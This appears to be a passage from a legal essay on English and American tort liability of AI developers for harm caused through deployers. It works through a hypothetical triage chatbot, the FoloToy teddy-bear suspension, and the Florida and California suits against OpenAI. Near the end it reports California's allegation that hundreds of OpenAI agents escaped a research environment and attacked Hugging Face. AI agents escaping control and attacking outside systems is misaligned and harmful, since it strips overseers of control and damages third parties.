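A talking teddy bear tested these powers in November 2025. Kumma cost $99, was made in China and was sold by FoloToy, a company in Singapore. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. On 13 November the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, published tests in which the bear gave instructions for finding knives and discussed sexual topics in detail. The bear also explained how to find and light matches, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

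By the next day OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and a spokesperson later confirmed this to NPR. OpenAI therefore had rules that covered the toy and could enforce them against a foreign company in which it was not known to own any shares. It could cut off the model the bear relied on to converse, a much stronger power than Loblaw had over its supplier.

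OpenAI's detection was less impressive. The suspension came after outsiders tested the toy by talking to it, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI had noticed the problem first. Perhaps it could have. If FoloToy's standing instructions told the model to play a friendly bear for children, those instructions would have passed through OpenAI's servers along with the answers about matches. A filter that checked each answer separately might still have missed the danger, because advice on lighting a match is harmless to most adults.

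PIRG's tests also had limits. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that the researchers thought children were unlikely to use the word "kink" or ask follow-up questions as an adult would. They were surprised by how readily the bear continued the conversation and introduced new explicit ideas. The researchers were testing for possible harm and did not have to show that the bear had injured a child.

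OpenAI could not recall the bears already in people's homes or stop FoloToy from connecting them to another developer's model. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, welcomed the removal of one product but called it "far from a systemic fix", since plenty of other AI toys remained on sale. After the report, OpenAI could no longer say it was unaware of the danger. If it had let FoloToy back without checking for changes, a child hurt by the bear would have had much better evidence against OpenAI.

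### Who bears the loss under the contract?

A developer with great power over a deployer may still accept very little financial responsibility towards it. Whittaker notes that companies in the supply chain are generally free to divide risks by contract, and refers readers to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Risky Business* for how those negotiations work in practice. The terms depend largely on bargaining power, so a small app company may have to accept the developer's standard ones.

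Those terms usually favour the supplier. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) says that under many contracts for AI agents, the customer bears the risk of what the agents do. Unless the customer negotiates hard, suppliers typically provide the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, reliability and fitness for purpose. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, warns that suppliers often limit their liability to a fraction of the fees paid, and that the customer may have little or no right to find out how the AI makes decisions. A developer may therefore be able to read all of an app's traffic while the app company cannot inspect the model.

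Suppose the app company pays £20,000 a year for access to the model, and the contract caps the developer's liability at half that amount. A fault in the model leads the app to recommend a dangerous dose, and a court orders the app company to pay the injured customer £2 million. If the cap is valid, the app company can recover no more than £10,000 from the developer under the contract. It must pay the rest itself or through its insurance.

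Some contracts also require the deployer to indemnify the developer, which means covering the developer's losses if a third party sues it. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023) compared developers' terms and found that Anthropic's indemnity clause was then the broadest. A business using Anthropic's API had to cover essentially any claim related to that use, even if it had complied with Anthropic's terms. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argued that smaller businesses probably could not negotiate changes and might not understand the risk they were accepting. Those terms are three years old, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic requires now.

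An indemnity from the deployer does not stop an injured customer from suing the developer. If she wins, the developer pays her and then claims the money back from the deployer. This works well if the deployer is a large bank, but if it is an app company without the assets to pay, the indemnity is worth almost nothing and the developer bears the loss.

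## Would an English court find that an AI developer owed a duty to the victim?

A developer has to bear that loss only if the injured customer can show that it owed her a duty. English courts have decided very few AI cases, and none appears to settle whether a developer owes such a duty. The answer depends largely on what she says the developer did wrong.

### A badly made model and a badly used one

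Suppose the medicines app recommends a dangerous dose because the developer trained its model on mislabelled prescriptions. The customer can rely on the manufacturer's duty to consumers from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, without needing *Chandler*, because her complaint is about how the developer made the model. A language model is very different from the bottle of ginger beer in *Donoghue*, but negligence is not confined to physical goods, and a judge could extend the duty by analogy.

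*Chandler* is useful if the model was sound but the app company used it badly, or if the company worth suing did not build the model. For example, a holding company might own both the developer and the app company, and run safety checks for both, without training any models itself.

A maker's duty arises from supplying a product to others, so the claimant need not show that the developer had any power over the app company. But this duty mainly covers the state of the model when the developer supplied it and the warnings that came with it. The developer can answer that somebody else altered the model or should have tested it. A *Chandler* duty arises from a company's involvement in another company's business. It can cover what the app company did with a model that had no defect, but the claimant must prove the developer's involvement. A claimant with evidence for both duties would normally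 rely on both.

The two complaints overlap when a developer knows of a weakness in its model and doesn't disclose it. In *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada held the maker of a breast implant liable for not adequately warning surgeons that the implant could rupture. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce cites *Hollis* as an example of how liability may divide between a doctor and a supplier. A developer that knows its model misses certain illnesses might similarly have to warn the companies that build medical products on it.

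### What the taskforce thinks

The taskforce published its non-binding *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on 7 July 2026. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) names Sir Geoffrey Vos as the taskforce's chair. Vos was one of the two Court of Appeal judges who ruled for Shell in *Okpabi*. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the statement's warning that nobody should rely on it for "any particular circumstances". But Whittaker reports that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

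Detailed summaries by the law firms A&O Shearman and Freshfields don't mention *Chandler* or *Vedanta*, and they deal with supply chains rather than corporate groups. The argument about parents therefore has to come mainly from the cases. The taskforce's views on foreseeability and control are still useful because they apply to a parent as much as to a licensor.

The taskforce calls a company that trains a general-purpose model a "foundation model developer", and a company that builds a product on it an "application developer". In most examples so far, the app company is the application developer. In the taskforce's own example, the maker of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot.

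The taskforce thinks a foundation model developer is less likely to owe a duty, because its model has so many possible uses that the developer may not foresee a particular one. Mandagere reads the statement as accepting that a duty may exist where harm foreseeably results from a foreseeable use. Many uses are foreseeable, such as medical use of a model that its developer advertises to clinics, but after *Caparo* foreseeability alone does not create a duty.

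The position is less clear if a use was foreseeable but nobody tested it properly. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* describes the January 2026 draft as protecting foundation model developers where the use was both unforeseeable and not tested enough by somebody further down the chain. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the final version as protecting them where the use was either unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The final wording protects developers in more cases, but it is harder to justify, because a developer with a million business customers can easily foresee that some of them will skip the testing.

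The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning that users have limited control over it and cannot easily predict its outputs or follow its reasoning. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from a system acting autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. On this view, a developer could not usually avoid liability by saying that the harmful output was the model's doing. Mandagere explains the analogy with a child, whose limited independence does not usually relieve a careless adult of liability.

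A knife manufacturer is not generally liable when a buyer stabs someone, even though it knows that some buyers will. The taskforce thinks AI developers are in much the same position when someone deliberately misuses their systems, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. A&O Shearman doubt that the comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do much more damage. A developer that runs its own model can also cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a manufacturer cannot control a knife after selling it.

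### A chatbot that recommends rest

A woman has had back pain for a month. One evening her legs feel weak and she goes numb between the thighs, so she types her symptoms into a medical triage chatbot, which advises people how urgently they need care. It wrongly tells her to stay at home and see a doctor if the pain lasts another week. She has cauda equina syndrome, in which pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine can cause lasting damage unless surgeons relieve it quickly. She reaches hospital two days later and never fully recovers the use of her legs.

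The deployer is a small company that sells the chatbot to employers as a benefit for their staff. After some employers complained that the chatbot told too many people to go to hospital, the company instructed the model to recommend hospital only when it was certain of an emergency. Without that instruction, the model would probably have told her to go to hospital that night.

The deployer was plainly careless, but it is insolvent, and its insurance excludes advice generated by AI. That leaves the victim with a claim against the developer, whose model was reasonably good. Her claim depends on how involved the developer was in the deployer's use of the model.

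### The developer as parent

Suppose first that the developer owns the deployer. The developer's group safety policy requires every health product to pass simulated emergencies before launch and after each change. The parent's safety team audits the results and can stop a release. In its last audit, the team found that the new instruction made the chatbot miss emergencies. The subsidiary promised to remove the instruction, but nobody checked that it had.

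Most of the *Chandler* indicators are easy to satisfy. The audit shows that the parent knew the chatbot was unsafe. The parent also knew more than its subsidiary about how instructions affect the model, and the subsidiary was used to changing its products when the safety team told it to.

The parent's best answer, on the remaining indicator, is that the two companies are not in the same business, because it builds a general-purpose model and its subsidiary gives medical advice. But Lady Justice Arden asked only whether the businesses were the same "in a relevant respect". Here the danger came from the way an instruction changed the model's answers, which is the developer's business. The parent's argument would be stronger if the subsidiary's doctors had left numbness off a list of warning signs, because a software company may know no more about spinal nerves than its customers do. Even then,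 under *Vedanta* the patient could argue that the parent had taken part in managing safety, whatever business it was in.

Her best route under *Vedanta* is to argue that the parent issued a safety policy and took active steps to make its subsidiary follow it. The safety team's power to stop a release also supports an argument that parent and subsidiary managed releases jointly. A claim that the policy itself was defective would need different facts, such as test cases that included heart attacks and strokes but no spinal emergencies. If the group's website said that its experts checked every health product, she could add the holding-out route, though no English court has yet held a parent liable on that basis.

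The victim can be owed a duty even though she never worked for the subsidiary, since the villagers in *Vedanta* had not worked for the mine. The parent could argue that a duty to her would mean a duty to everyone who uses any of its subsidiaries' products. Lord Justice Sales's dissent in *Okpabi* suggests the reply that a parent which chooses to supervise fifty products cannot object to owing a duty to the users of all fifty.

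A court would probably find a duty if the documents proved these facts. The result should be the same if the parent were a holding company that had never trained a model, provided its own staff ran the audits. If the parent had only appointed the subsidiary's directors, the case would be much more like *Renwick*, and the claimant would probably lose.

### The developer as licensor

Now suppose the developer owns no shares in the deployer. Its licence allows the deployer to build a health product, but the developer must approve each new version before it goes on sale. The developer approved the version with the dangerous instruction.

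The answer depends on what the reviewers examined. If they read the instructions and tested the chatbot on medical questions, the developer shared in the decision that injured the patient. She could then rely on the *Vedanta* route of joint management, and on Mr Justice Wright's comparison in *Connelly* between a parent and an outside safety consultant. If they only checked that the chatbot displayed the developer's logo correctly, their approval is weak evidence of a duty because it did not concern safety.

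If the review did cover safety, the *Chandler* indicators fit fairly well. The developer knew more about the model and should have seen that the instruction was unsafe. The deployer could reasonably treat approval as a sign that the developer had found no serious problem. The developer would reply that the contract made the deployer responsible for clinical safety. That term is evidence against a duty, but it does not bind the patient. Arden accepted in *Chandler* that two companies can divide responsibility for safety, so this developer might owe a duty to review the instructions carefully without having to check every piece of medical advice.

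The patient has a reasonable claim that a judge would probably allow to go to trial. It is weaker than the claim against the parent because no English court has yet held a company liable on this reasoning for a business it had no stake in.

### The developer behind a reseller

In the third version, the developer sells plain API access through a cloud company, which runs the model and stores the traffic. The developer has never heard of the chatbot. The developer's usage rules forbid medical triage unless a clinician supervises it, and allow the developer to cut off any business that breaks them. The deployer agreed to the rules but ignored them.

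The patient might argue that the rules show the developer took responsibility for medical safety, and the developer would reply that it wrote them to protect itself from lawsuits and bad publicity. The rules could well do both, and a rule requiring a clinician's supervision has no obvious purpose except to prevent bad medical advice. But writing the rule is weak evidence of responsibility if the developer did nothing to enforce it. The codes of conduct in *Das* did not create a duty, even though the retailer had paid for some inspections.

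The right to cut off a customer also does not create a duty by itself. Deka Chambers' *The Line of Duty* (2023) explains that the police do not owe someone a duty merely because they have the power to protect that person. A developer could rely on this point too, because 1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve appears in the Supreme Court for the claimant* (2018) notes that the same basic rules of tort apply to public bodies and private persons.

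She could try to bring her case within the exception for control over a source of danger. The Supreme Court recently cast doubt on the scope of that exception in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), where police officers attended an accident on an icy road and then left, and another driver died there soon afterwards. The court found no clear authority that control over a danger the defendant did not create is enough to establish a duty, outside cases of parental or similar responsibility. Deka Chambers' *Judgment handed down in Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) notes that the court left the question open because the claim would have failed on the facts anyway. A developer does create its model, whereas the police did not create the ice. But in this example the danger came mainly from the deployer's instruction.

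The number of possible victims is a further problem. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), the police had mishandled an emergency call from a woman whose former partner then killed her. The majority held that the police owed her no private duty of protection, partly because such a duty "could not be rationally confined". A developer could argue that a duty to everyone affected by any use of its model would be just as open-ended. Large numbers alone do not rule out a duty, since a car manufacturer owes one to millions of drivers. The difficulty is finding something that connects the developer to this patient and not to the whole public.

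A warning could supply that connection. Suppose a doctor had emailed the developer a month earlier, naming the chatbot and attaching examples of emergencies it had missed, and the developer had confirmed the fault but done nothing. The people at risk would then be the users of one known product, and the developer could have asked the cloud company to cut the chatbot off. Under the taskforce's draft, a company could be liable for failing to control a dangerous system when it has "special powers" to do so, although the taskforce expected such cases to be rare and was discussing deliberate misuse. The deployer here was only careless, and judges are generally slower to find that a later person's carelessness breaks the chain of causation than that deliberate misuse does.

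If the developer sold access directly and ran the model itself, the patient could also argue that it had supplied the dangerous advice, not merely failed to stop somebody else from doing so. The answer would have come from the developer's own servers. No English court appears to have considered this argument. A judge might well reply that the developer was only running its customer's software, but the argument becomes stronger once the developer knows what the answers look like. Where the cloud company runs the model, the same argument would apply to the cloud company.

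The taskforce's view that safety updates can be evidence of an assumed duty might also help her. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce cites *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal considered developers who controlled cryptocurrency software and updated it to fix bugs. The court thought it arguable that they owed duties of loyalty to owners whose coins had allegedly been stolen. But a duty of loyalty is quite different from a duty to prevent injury, and routine updates to a model with millions of users are weak evidence that its developer assumed a duty over triage. An update meant to improve medical answers would be better evidence.

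A&O Shearman acknowledge that the taskforce's view could discourage updates. They think the incentive to keep issuing them is probably stronger, because a company that leaves a known fault unfixed is more likely to injure someone and more likely to be in breach if it owes a duty. This argument is persuasive for serious faults, but less so for minor ones that seem unlikely to lead to a claim.

The patient's claim against the developer is weak without the doctor's email. The email makes the claim arguable, and the outcome would then probably depend on how much the developer knew and how easily it could have acted.

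### The developer that published its weights

Finally, suppose the deployer downloaded the model's weights, fine-tuned them on medical records and ran the chatbot on its own computers. The developer may not know that the deployer exists.

The developer still knows more than the deployer about the original model, but that knowledge is less useful after the fine-tuning. None of the other *Chandler* indicators fits, because the developer does not manage any part of the deployer's business and cannot enforce a policy there. The *Vedanta* routes do not help the victim either, unless the developer had published a guide to building medical chatbots that recommended the dangerous instruction and the deployer had followed it. In that case, the developer might have given defective advice.

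The patient could compare the developer with the ship-seller in *Begum*, which allegedly created a danger by selling a tanker for scrap. But that company knew roughly where its one ship was going, while a developer whose model has been downloaded 100,000 times knows only that some users will be careless. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger by making a system without suitable safeguards, but this model was reasonably safe until the deployer changed it.

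Her *Chandler* claim would very probably fail. If the maker had built the original model carelessly, and it missed spinal emergencies even without the instruction, she could still rely on the maker's duty.

### What the developer should have done

If there is a duty, the patient must prove breach. A&O Shearman expect courts to look at expert evidence, industry guidance and how the defendant chose and tested its model. Training poses a particular difficulty, because even a model's developer may not know how the model reaches its answers. Mandagere reports that the taskforce would therefore focus on the training data and how the developer tested the outputs.

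A developer may escape liability if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted the kind of failure that occurred. That defence would be weak here, because if a company tells a model to recommend hospital only when it is certain, the model will foreseeably miss some emergencies. Developers would have a stronger defence in their own precautions. A&O Shearman note that the major developers have extensive safeguards that may show they took reasonable care.

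The alleged breach, and the difficulty of proving that it mattered, change with the developer's position:

| Developer's position | What it arguably failed to do | Main difficulty with causation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Check that its subsidiary had removed the instruction | Slight, because it could have ordered the removal |
| Licensor | Refuse to approve the instruction | The deployer might have added it after approval |
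| Seller through a reseller | Act on the doctor's email | The deployer might have switched to another developer's model |
| Publisher of weights | Warn users about medical use | The deployer might have ignored the warning |

### Proving that it would have made a difference

To prove causation, the patient must show that an operation that night would probably have prevented her injury, which would require evidence from surgeons. She must also show that she would probably have gone to hospital if the developer had taken reasonable care.

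The model's opacity may matter less than one would expect. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce expects experts to experiment by reviewing the prompts and testing different scenarios. Suppose they put the patient's question to the same version of the model 500 times with the deployer's instruction and 500 times without it. The model recommends hospital in 60 answers with the instruction and in 470 without it. The experts have then shown that the instruction probably made the difference, even though nobody has explained how the model works.

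The experiment is possible only if somebody kept the question, the instruction and the right version of the model. Enyo Law advise lawyers to consider early how to preserve audit logs, test records and model cards (documents describing a model's design and limits). If the records are missing because the defendant failed to keep them, a judge may treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). It applies where the defendant's own breach caused the difficulty, so it is not obvious that a judge should hold missing logs against the developer if the insolvent deployer lost them.

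The reseller example is harder, because the developer could say that if it had cut off the chatbot, the deployer would have connected it to a rival's model within the hour and kept the same instruction. The patient would reply that the rival's model might have answered differently, or that the chatbot would still have been offline on the evening she asked her question. Experts could test the rival's model too, but they would be investigating a hypothetical. A parent can hardly use this defence, because it could have told its subsidiary to remove the instruction whichever model the subsidiary used.

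The developer might also argue that the deployer's carelessness broke the chain of causation. That argument should fail if the developer's duty was to guard against exactly that carelessness, since the duty would otherwise be worthless.

Courts sometimes relax the usual rule that a claimant must prove the harm would not have happened but for the breach. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002), science could not show which of several exposures to asbestos had caused a cancer, and the House of Lords accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks courts might treat some AI cases similarly. Its final statement adds a separate principle, material contribution to damage. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one run by AI. Each negligently discharges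 the same amount of waste into a river, and together they raise the pollution above a harmful threshold.

The patient would need neither principle if the experiment worked. She might need the material contribution principle if the developer had carelessly weakened the model's caution and the deployer's instruction had weakened it further, but that principle applies only where both companies were at fault.

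The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) responds to the taskforce's draft and is less optimistic. The association warned that uncertainty over causation would make these cases very risky for law firms, so injured people would struggle to find lawyers. Claimants are unlikely to have access to the software before they sue, and the company responsible may be abroad. The association also objected to the draft's suggestion that a system's learning of new behaviour could conceivably break the chain of causation, because it feared a "justice gap" in which nobody was liable. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that the taskforce thought courts would be slow to find that the chain had been broken in this way. The final version says much more about causation, but the association's practical complaint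 still applies because the patient has to pay for the experts.

### Sharing the bill

If the developer and the deployer are both liable for the same injury, the patient can generally recover full damages from either. The one that pays can then claim a fair contribution to those damages from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Suppose a court awards the victim £2 million and finds the deployer three-quarters responsible. The developer pays her in full and is entitled to recover £1.5 million from the deployer. If the deployer is insolvent and its creditors receive four pence in the pound, the developer recovers only £60,000. It has then paid £1.94 million for an injury that was mostly the deployer's fault. This is harsh on the developer, but otherwise the victim would bear the loss caused by the deployer's insolvency.

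Her own conduct could reduce the award, though under the taskforce's approach courts are less likely to blame a member of the public than a business. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing it is dangerous. A judge might reduce her damages if she had read a clear warning from the chatbot to go to hospital for numbness. If no warning appeared, she had much less reason to doubt the advice.

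She would be in a far better position if an NHS trust had provided the chatbot as part of her care. A hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so it is liable if an outside company carelessly performs part of the care it has undertaken to provide. In the taskforce's example, a trust cannot escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, even if the trust took every reasonable step.

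The trust would then seek contribution from the developer. The question of duty would remain, because the 1978 Act allows contribution only from someone who is also liable for the same damage. The trust would have to prove much of what the patient would have had to, though it could better afford experts. It might instead claim under its contract, but according to *New tech, old law* (Bishop, Richards-Gaskin and colleagues, 2026), AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens when customers use their products.

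### Why lost money is harder to recover

If the patient earned £40,000 a year and cannot work again, she can claim her lost earnings as part of the damages for her injury. The position is different for a healthy electrician who loses a £9,000 contract because the same chatbot wrongly tells him that he has a contagious illness and should stay at home for a fortnight. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, because it does not result from injury to him or damage to his property.

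English courts are wary of such claims, partly because financial losses spread easily. The electrician's customer may have to delay opening a shop, and the shop's suppliers may then lose orders. People who do business together can also divide these risks in a contract, which an accident victim usually cannot do.

The electrician would therefore need a special relationship in which the developer had assumed responsibility to him. In *Chandler*, Arden accepted that the law could attach responsibility to a parent because of what it did and knew, but for pure economic loss courts look more closely for a responsibility towards an identifiable person or group. HSF Kramer report the taskforce's draft view that a developer would generally need to know that people were likely to act on the advice for a known purpose. A developer who built the chatbot to order might know this, but the developer of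 a general-purpose model who had never heard of the chatbot rarely would. The auditors in *Caparo* escaped liability to an investor for a similar reason.

The electrician may also struggle to show that the developer gave the advice. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that a model's developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users, and that courts will probably look to the business that presented the chatbot as speaking for it. The electrician's strongest claim is therefore against the deployer, which is insolvent.

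Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives a larger example, in which a retailer uses AI to forecast Christmas demand. The system badly underestimates sales of a popular product, the retailer loses millions, and its shareholders complain that it misled the market. The retailer may have a contract with the company that sold it the forecasting tool, but it will often have none with the developer of the underlying model. If it wants the developer to be liable for bad forecasts, it will probably have to negotiate that before buying the tool.

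## How are courts outside England treating the companies behind an AI product?

Several American lawsuits over AI products name a parent company or a business partner as well as the company that ran the product. None appears to have produced a judgment after trial on whether the parent or partner is liable. Judges deciding these cases can draw on two American rules that developed separately from *Chandler* and are fairly similar to it.

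### A parent that runs the plant itself

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, that had badly polluted the soil and groundwater. CERCLA, a federal statute, makes the "operator" of a polluting facility pay to clean it up. A subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, owned the plant from 1965 to 1972, and the government wanted the parent to pay.

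The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government could hold the parent, CPC, liable either by piercing the corporate veil, if CPC had abused the subsidiary's separate personality, or by showing that CPC had itself operated the plant. Justice Souter stressed that operating a subsidiary is different from operating its plant. A parent counts as an operator only if it manages or directs work connected with the pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about environmental compliance.

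This left ordinary parents fairly safe. Souter thought that monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies were normal for an investor and did not make the parent an operator. When a director of both companies does the subsidiary's business, courts presume that he is acting for the subsidiary, much as Lord Justice Tomlinson assumed in *Renwick*. But CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, played a prominent part in how the plant dealt with toxic risks, although he held no post at the subsidiary. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to examine what he had done.

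Williams was in a similar position to Dr Smither, a Cape employee who visited the Uxbridge factory to discuss a worker's asbestosis. Under both *Bestfoods* and *Chandler*, a parent is liable for its own part in the dangerous activity, and the subsidiary remains a separate company. They differ mainly over budgets and general policies. Lady Justice Arden was willing to infer reliance from a parent's control over production and funding, and Lord Hamblen accepted in *Okpabi* that group-wide policies can sometimes be enough for a duty. *Bestfoods* was also decided under a pollution statute that does not require the government to prove carelessness, so it does not directly govern a negligence claim.

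Some state courts have nevertheless applied its reasoning to negligence claims. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a fire at an Illinois refinery blamed the parent company's cost-cutting for unsafe maintenance. The Illinois Supreme Court let the claim continue, but held that a bad budget alone is not enough. The parent must also have enforced its strategy through specific directions that went beyond the normal incidents of ownership and disregarded the subsidiary's interests. In *Chandler*, Cape asked for a similar exclusion of "normal incidents", and Arden refused it. A claimant whose best evidence is that the parent controlled the subsidiary's money would therefore probably do better in England than in Illinois.

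### A safety task done badly

The other American rule comes from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes the Restatements as summaries of the common law. The Restatements do not bind courts, but many states have adopted this section.

It applies when one person undertakes a service for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect somebody else. If he does the job carelessly and that third person suffers physical harm, he is liable if at least one of these conditions is met:

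- his carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- he had taken over a duty that the other person already owed to the victim;
- the harm occurred because the other person or the victim relied on him.

Share ownership is not part of this test. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp.* (1964), which applied the same principle shortly before the Institute published section 324A, the Illinois Supreme Court held an insurer with no stake in the construction business liable to workers who were killed or injured when a hoist fell on a building site. The insurer's engineers had carelessly carried out safety inspections of the site.

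Claimants have also used the rule against parent companies, with less success. In *Muniz v. National Can Corp.* (1984), an employee of a Puerto Rican subsidiary blamed the parent for his exposure to lead. A federal appeals court ruled for the parent because he could not show that it had positively undertaken to keep the plant safe. The parent's general concern about safety and occasional contact with the subsidiary were not enough.

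The third condition, reliance, is close to the fourth *Chandler* indicator. But David Chandler's complaint was largely that Cape had given no advice, and Arden held that Cape could be responsible because of what it knew and did, whether or not it had volunteered. An American judge would first ask what Cape had agreed or begun to do. Smither's visits and the chief chemist's research into dust might count as an undertaking, though perhaps a narrow one. A parent that knows a great deal and does nothing is therefore safer under section 324A than under *Chandler*.

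A licensor's position is almost the reverse. When the developer had only licensed its model, the English patient misdiagnosed by the triage chatbot had to argue by analogy with parent companies. An American patient in the same position could argue that the developer undertook to review the chatbot's instructions for safety, did so carelessly and led the deployer to rely on its approval. The developer would reply that its review covered only certain risks. American courts generally limit the duty to the task the defendant took on, so the outcome would depend heavily on the review form and the emails about it.

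### Florida's case against the OpenAI group

On 1 June 2026 the state of Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. Florida's attorney general called it the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI and Altman, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). The attorney general alleges that ChatGPT has helped people plan mass shootings, encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves and made children dependent on it. The claims include unfair trading, negligence, defective design and, against the companies alone, fraudulent misrepresentation. The state wants damages, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful breach of its consumer law.

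All the defendant companies are incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so the state must show that a Florida court has personal jurisdiction (legal power) over each one. American courts generally do not attribute a subsidiary's business in a state to its parent just because the parent owns the subsidiary. The state's lawyers therefore gave a separate reason for suing each company, and some reasons are much better than others.

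In paragraph 23, they say they are suing the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation because it establishes the whole organisation's safety mission, sets its subsidiaries' policies and business objectives, and publishes the specifications that govern how they develop and deploy ChatGPT. In English law, the claim resembles the *Vedanta* route under which a parent issues group-wide safety policies and takes active steps to have its subsidiaries follow them. If the state could identify a mistake in the specifications, the claim would also resemble the route based on defective policies.

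*Bestfoods* makes the American version harder, because parent companies normally set general policies. The state would have a stronger case if it showed that the specifications were detailed instructions on, for example, how the model should answer a suicidal teenager, and that people acting for the Foundation decided their content. It would also have to prove the facts behind paragraph 23, which are only allegations so far.

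The reasons for suing two of the other companies are weak. The state says that OpenAI Global is the direct parent of the company that runs ChatGPT and "thus benefits" from the business. An English judge would probably treat that like *Renwick*, where the parent had only held shares. The state also alleges that OpenAI Holdings owns the core technology and profits from it, but a company can own software without deciding how it is tested or sold.

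The negligence claim alleges that every defendant had the same duty to take care in designing, marketing and distributing ChatGPT, and that this duty was "assumed voluntarily, as a condition for the privilege" of selling it in Florida. The word "voluntarily" recalls section 324A, but a company does not volunteer for a duty that the law imposes as a condition of doing business. The state's argument is particularly weak against the Foundation if the Foundation sells nothing itself. The state may need internal documents to show which company did what.

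The state makes more specific allegations about Altman. Drawing largely on press reports, it says he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. OpenAI allegedly spent one week on an evaluation that needed months, to launch the model a day before a rival product from Google. If Altman took part in a wrong himself, the state can sue him without piercing the corporate veil.

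Those allegations could also help the case against the parent, but only if Altman was acting for the Foundation when he overruled the staff. The state describes him as chief executive of both the nonprofit and the for-profit companies. Under *Bestfoods*, a judge would presume that he made decisions about a subsidiary's product on the subsidiary's behalf. Minutes showing that he was carrying out the Foundation's instructions might rebut that presumption.

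So far the two sides in Florida's suit against OpenAI have mostly argued about which court should hear it, and that question has no bearing on whether any OpenAI company is liable. By July the case was in federal court and the state was trying to have it returned, Breckenridge reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to the state courts. Florida's lawyers had cited a federal statute on children's online privacy as evidence of unfair trading. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal court did not have jurisdiction over state consumer claims merely because they relied on breaches of a federal law.

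On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

OpenAI has relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, against a claimant who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She argues that the amendment does not cover OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the courts accept OpenAI's defence, a claimant could lose even with strong evidence that the parent controlled the product. English law has no equivalent constitutional defence to a negligence claim.

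### Harm before any customer is involved

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state named only two companies, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that the Foundation controls. It left room to add up to 100 defendants whose names it does not yet know.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, escaped the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards built into its public models, and had ignored or missed signs over the previous weeks that its agents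 were escaping. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

No deployer was involved, so OpenAI cannot say that another business did the dangerous work, as Maran could about the shipyard or Loblaw about the garment factory. The state therefore does not need *Chandler*, section 324A or any exception to the general rule about third parties to make its case against whichever company ran the tests. For the same reason, the lawsuit is a poor guide to what a developer owes people whom a licensee injures.

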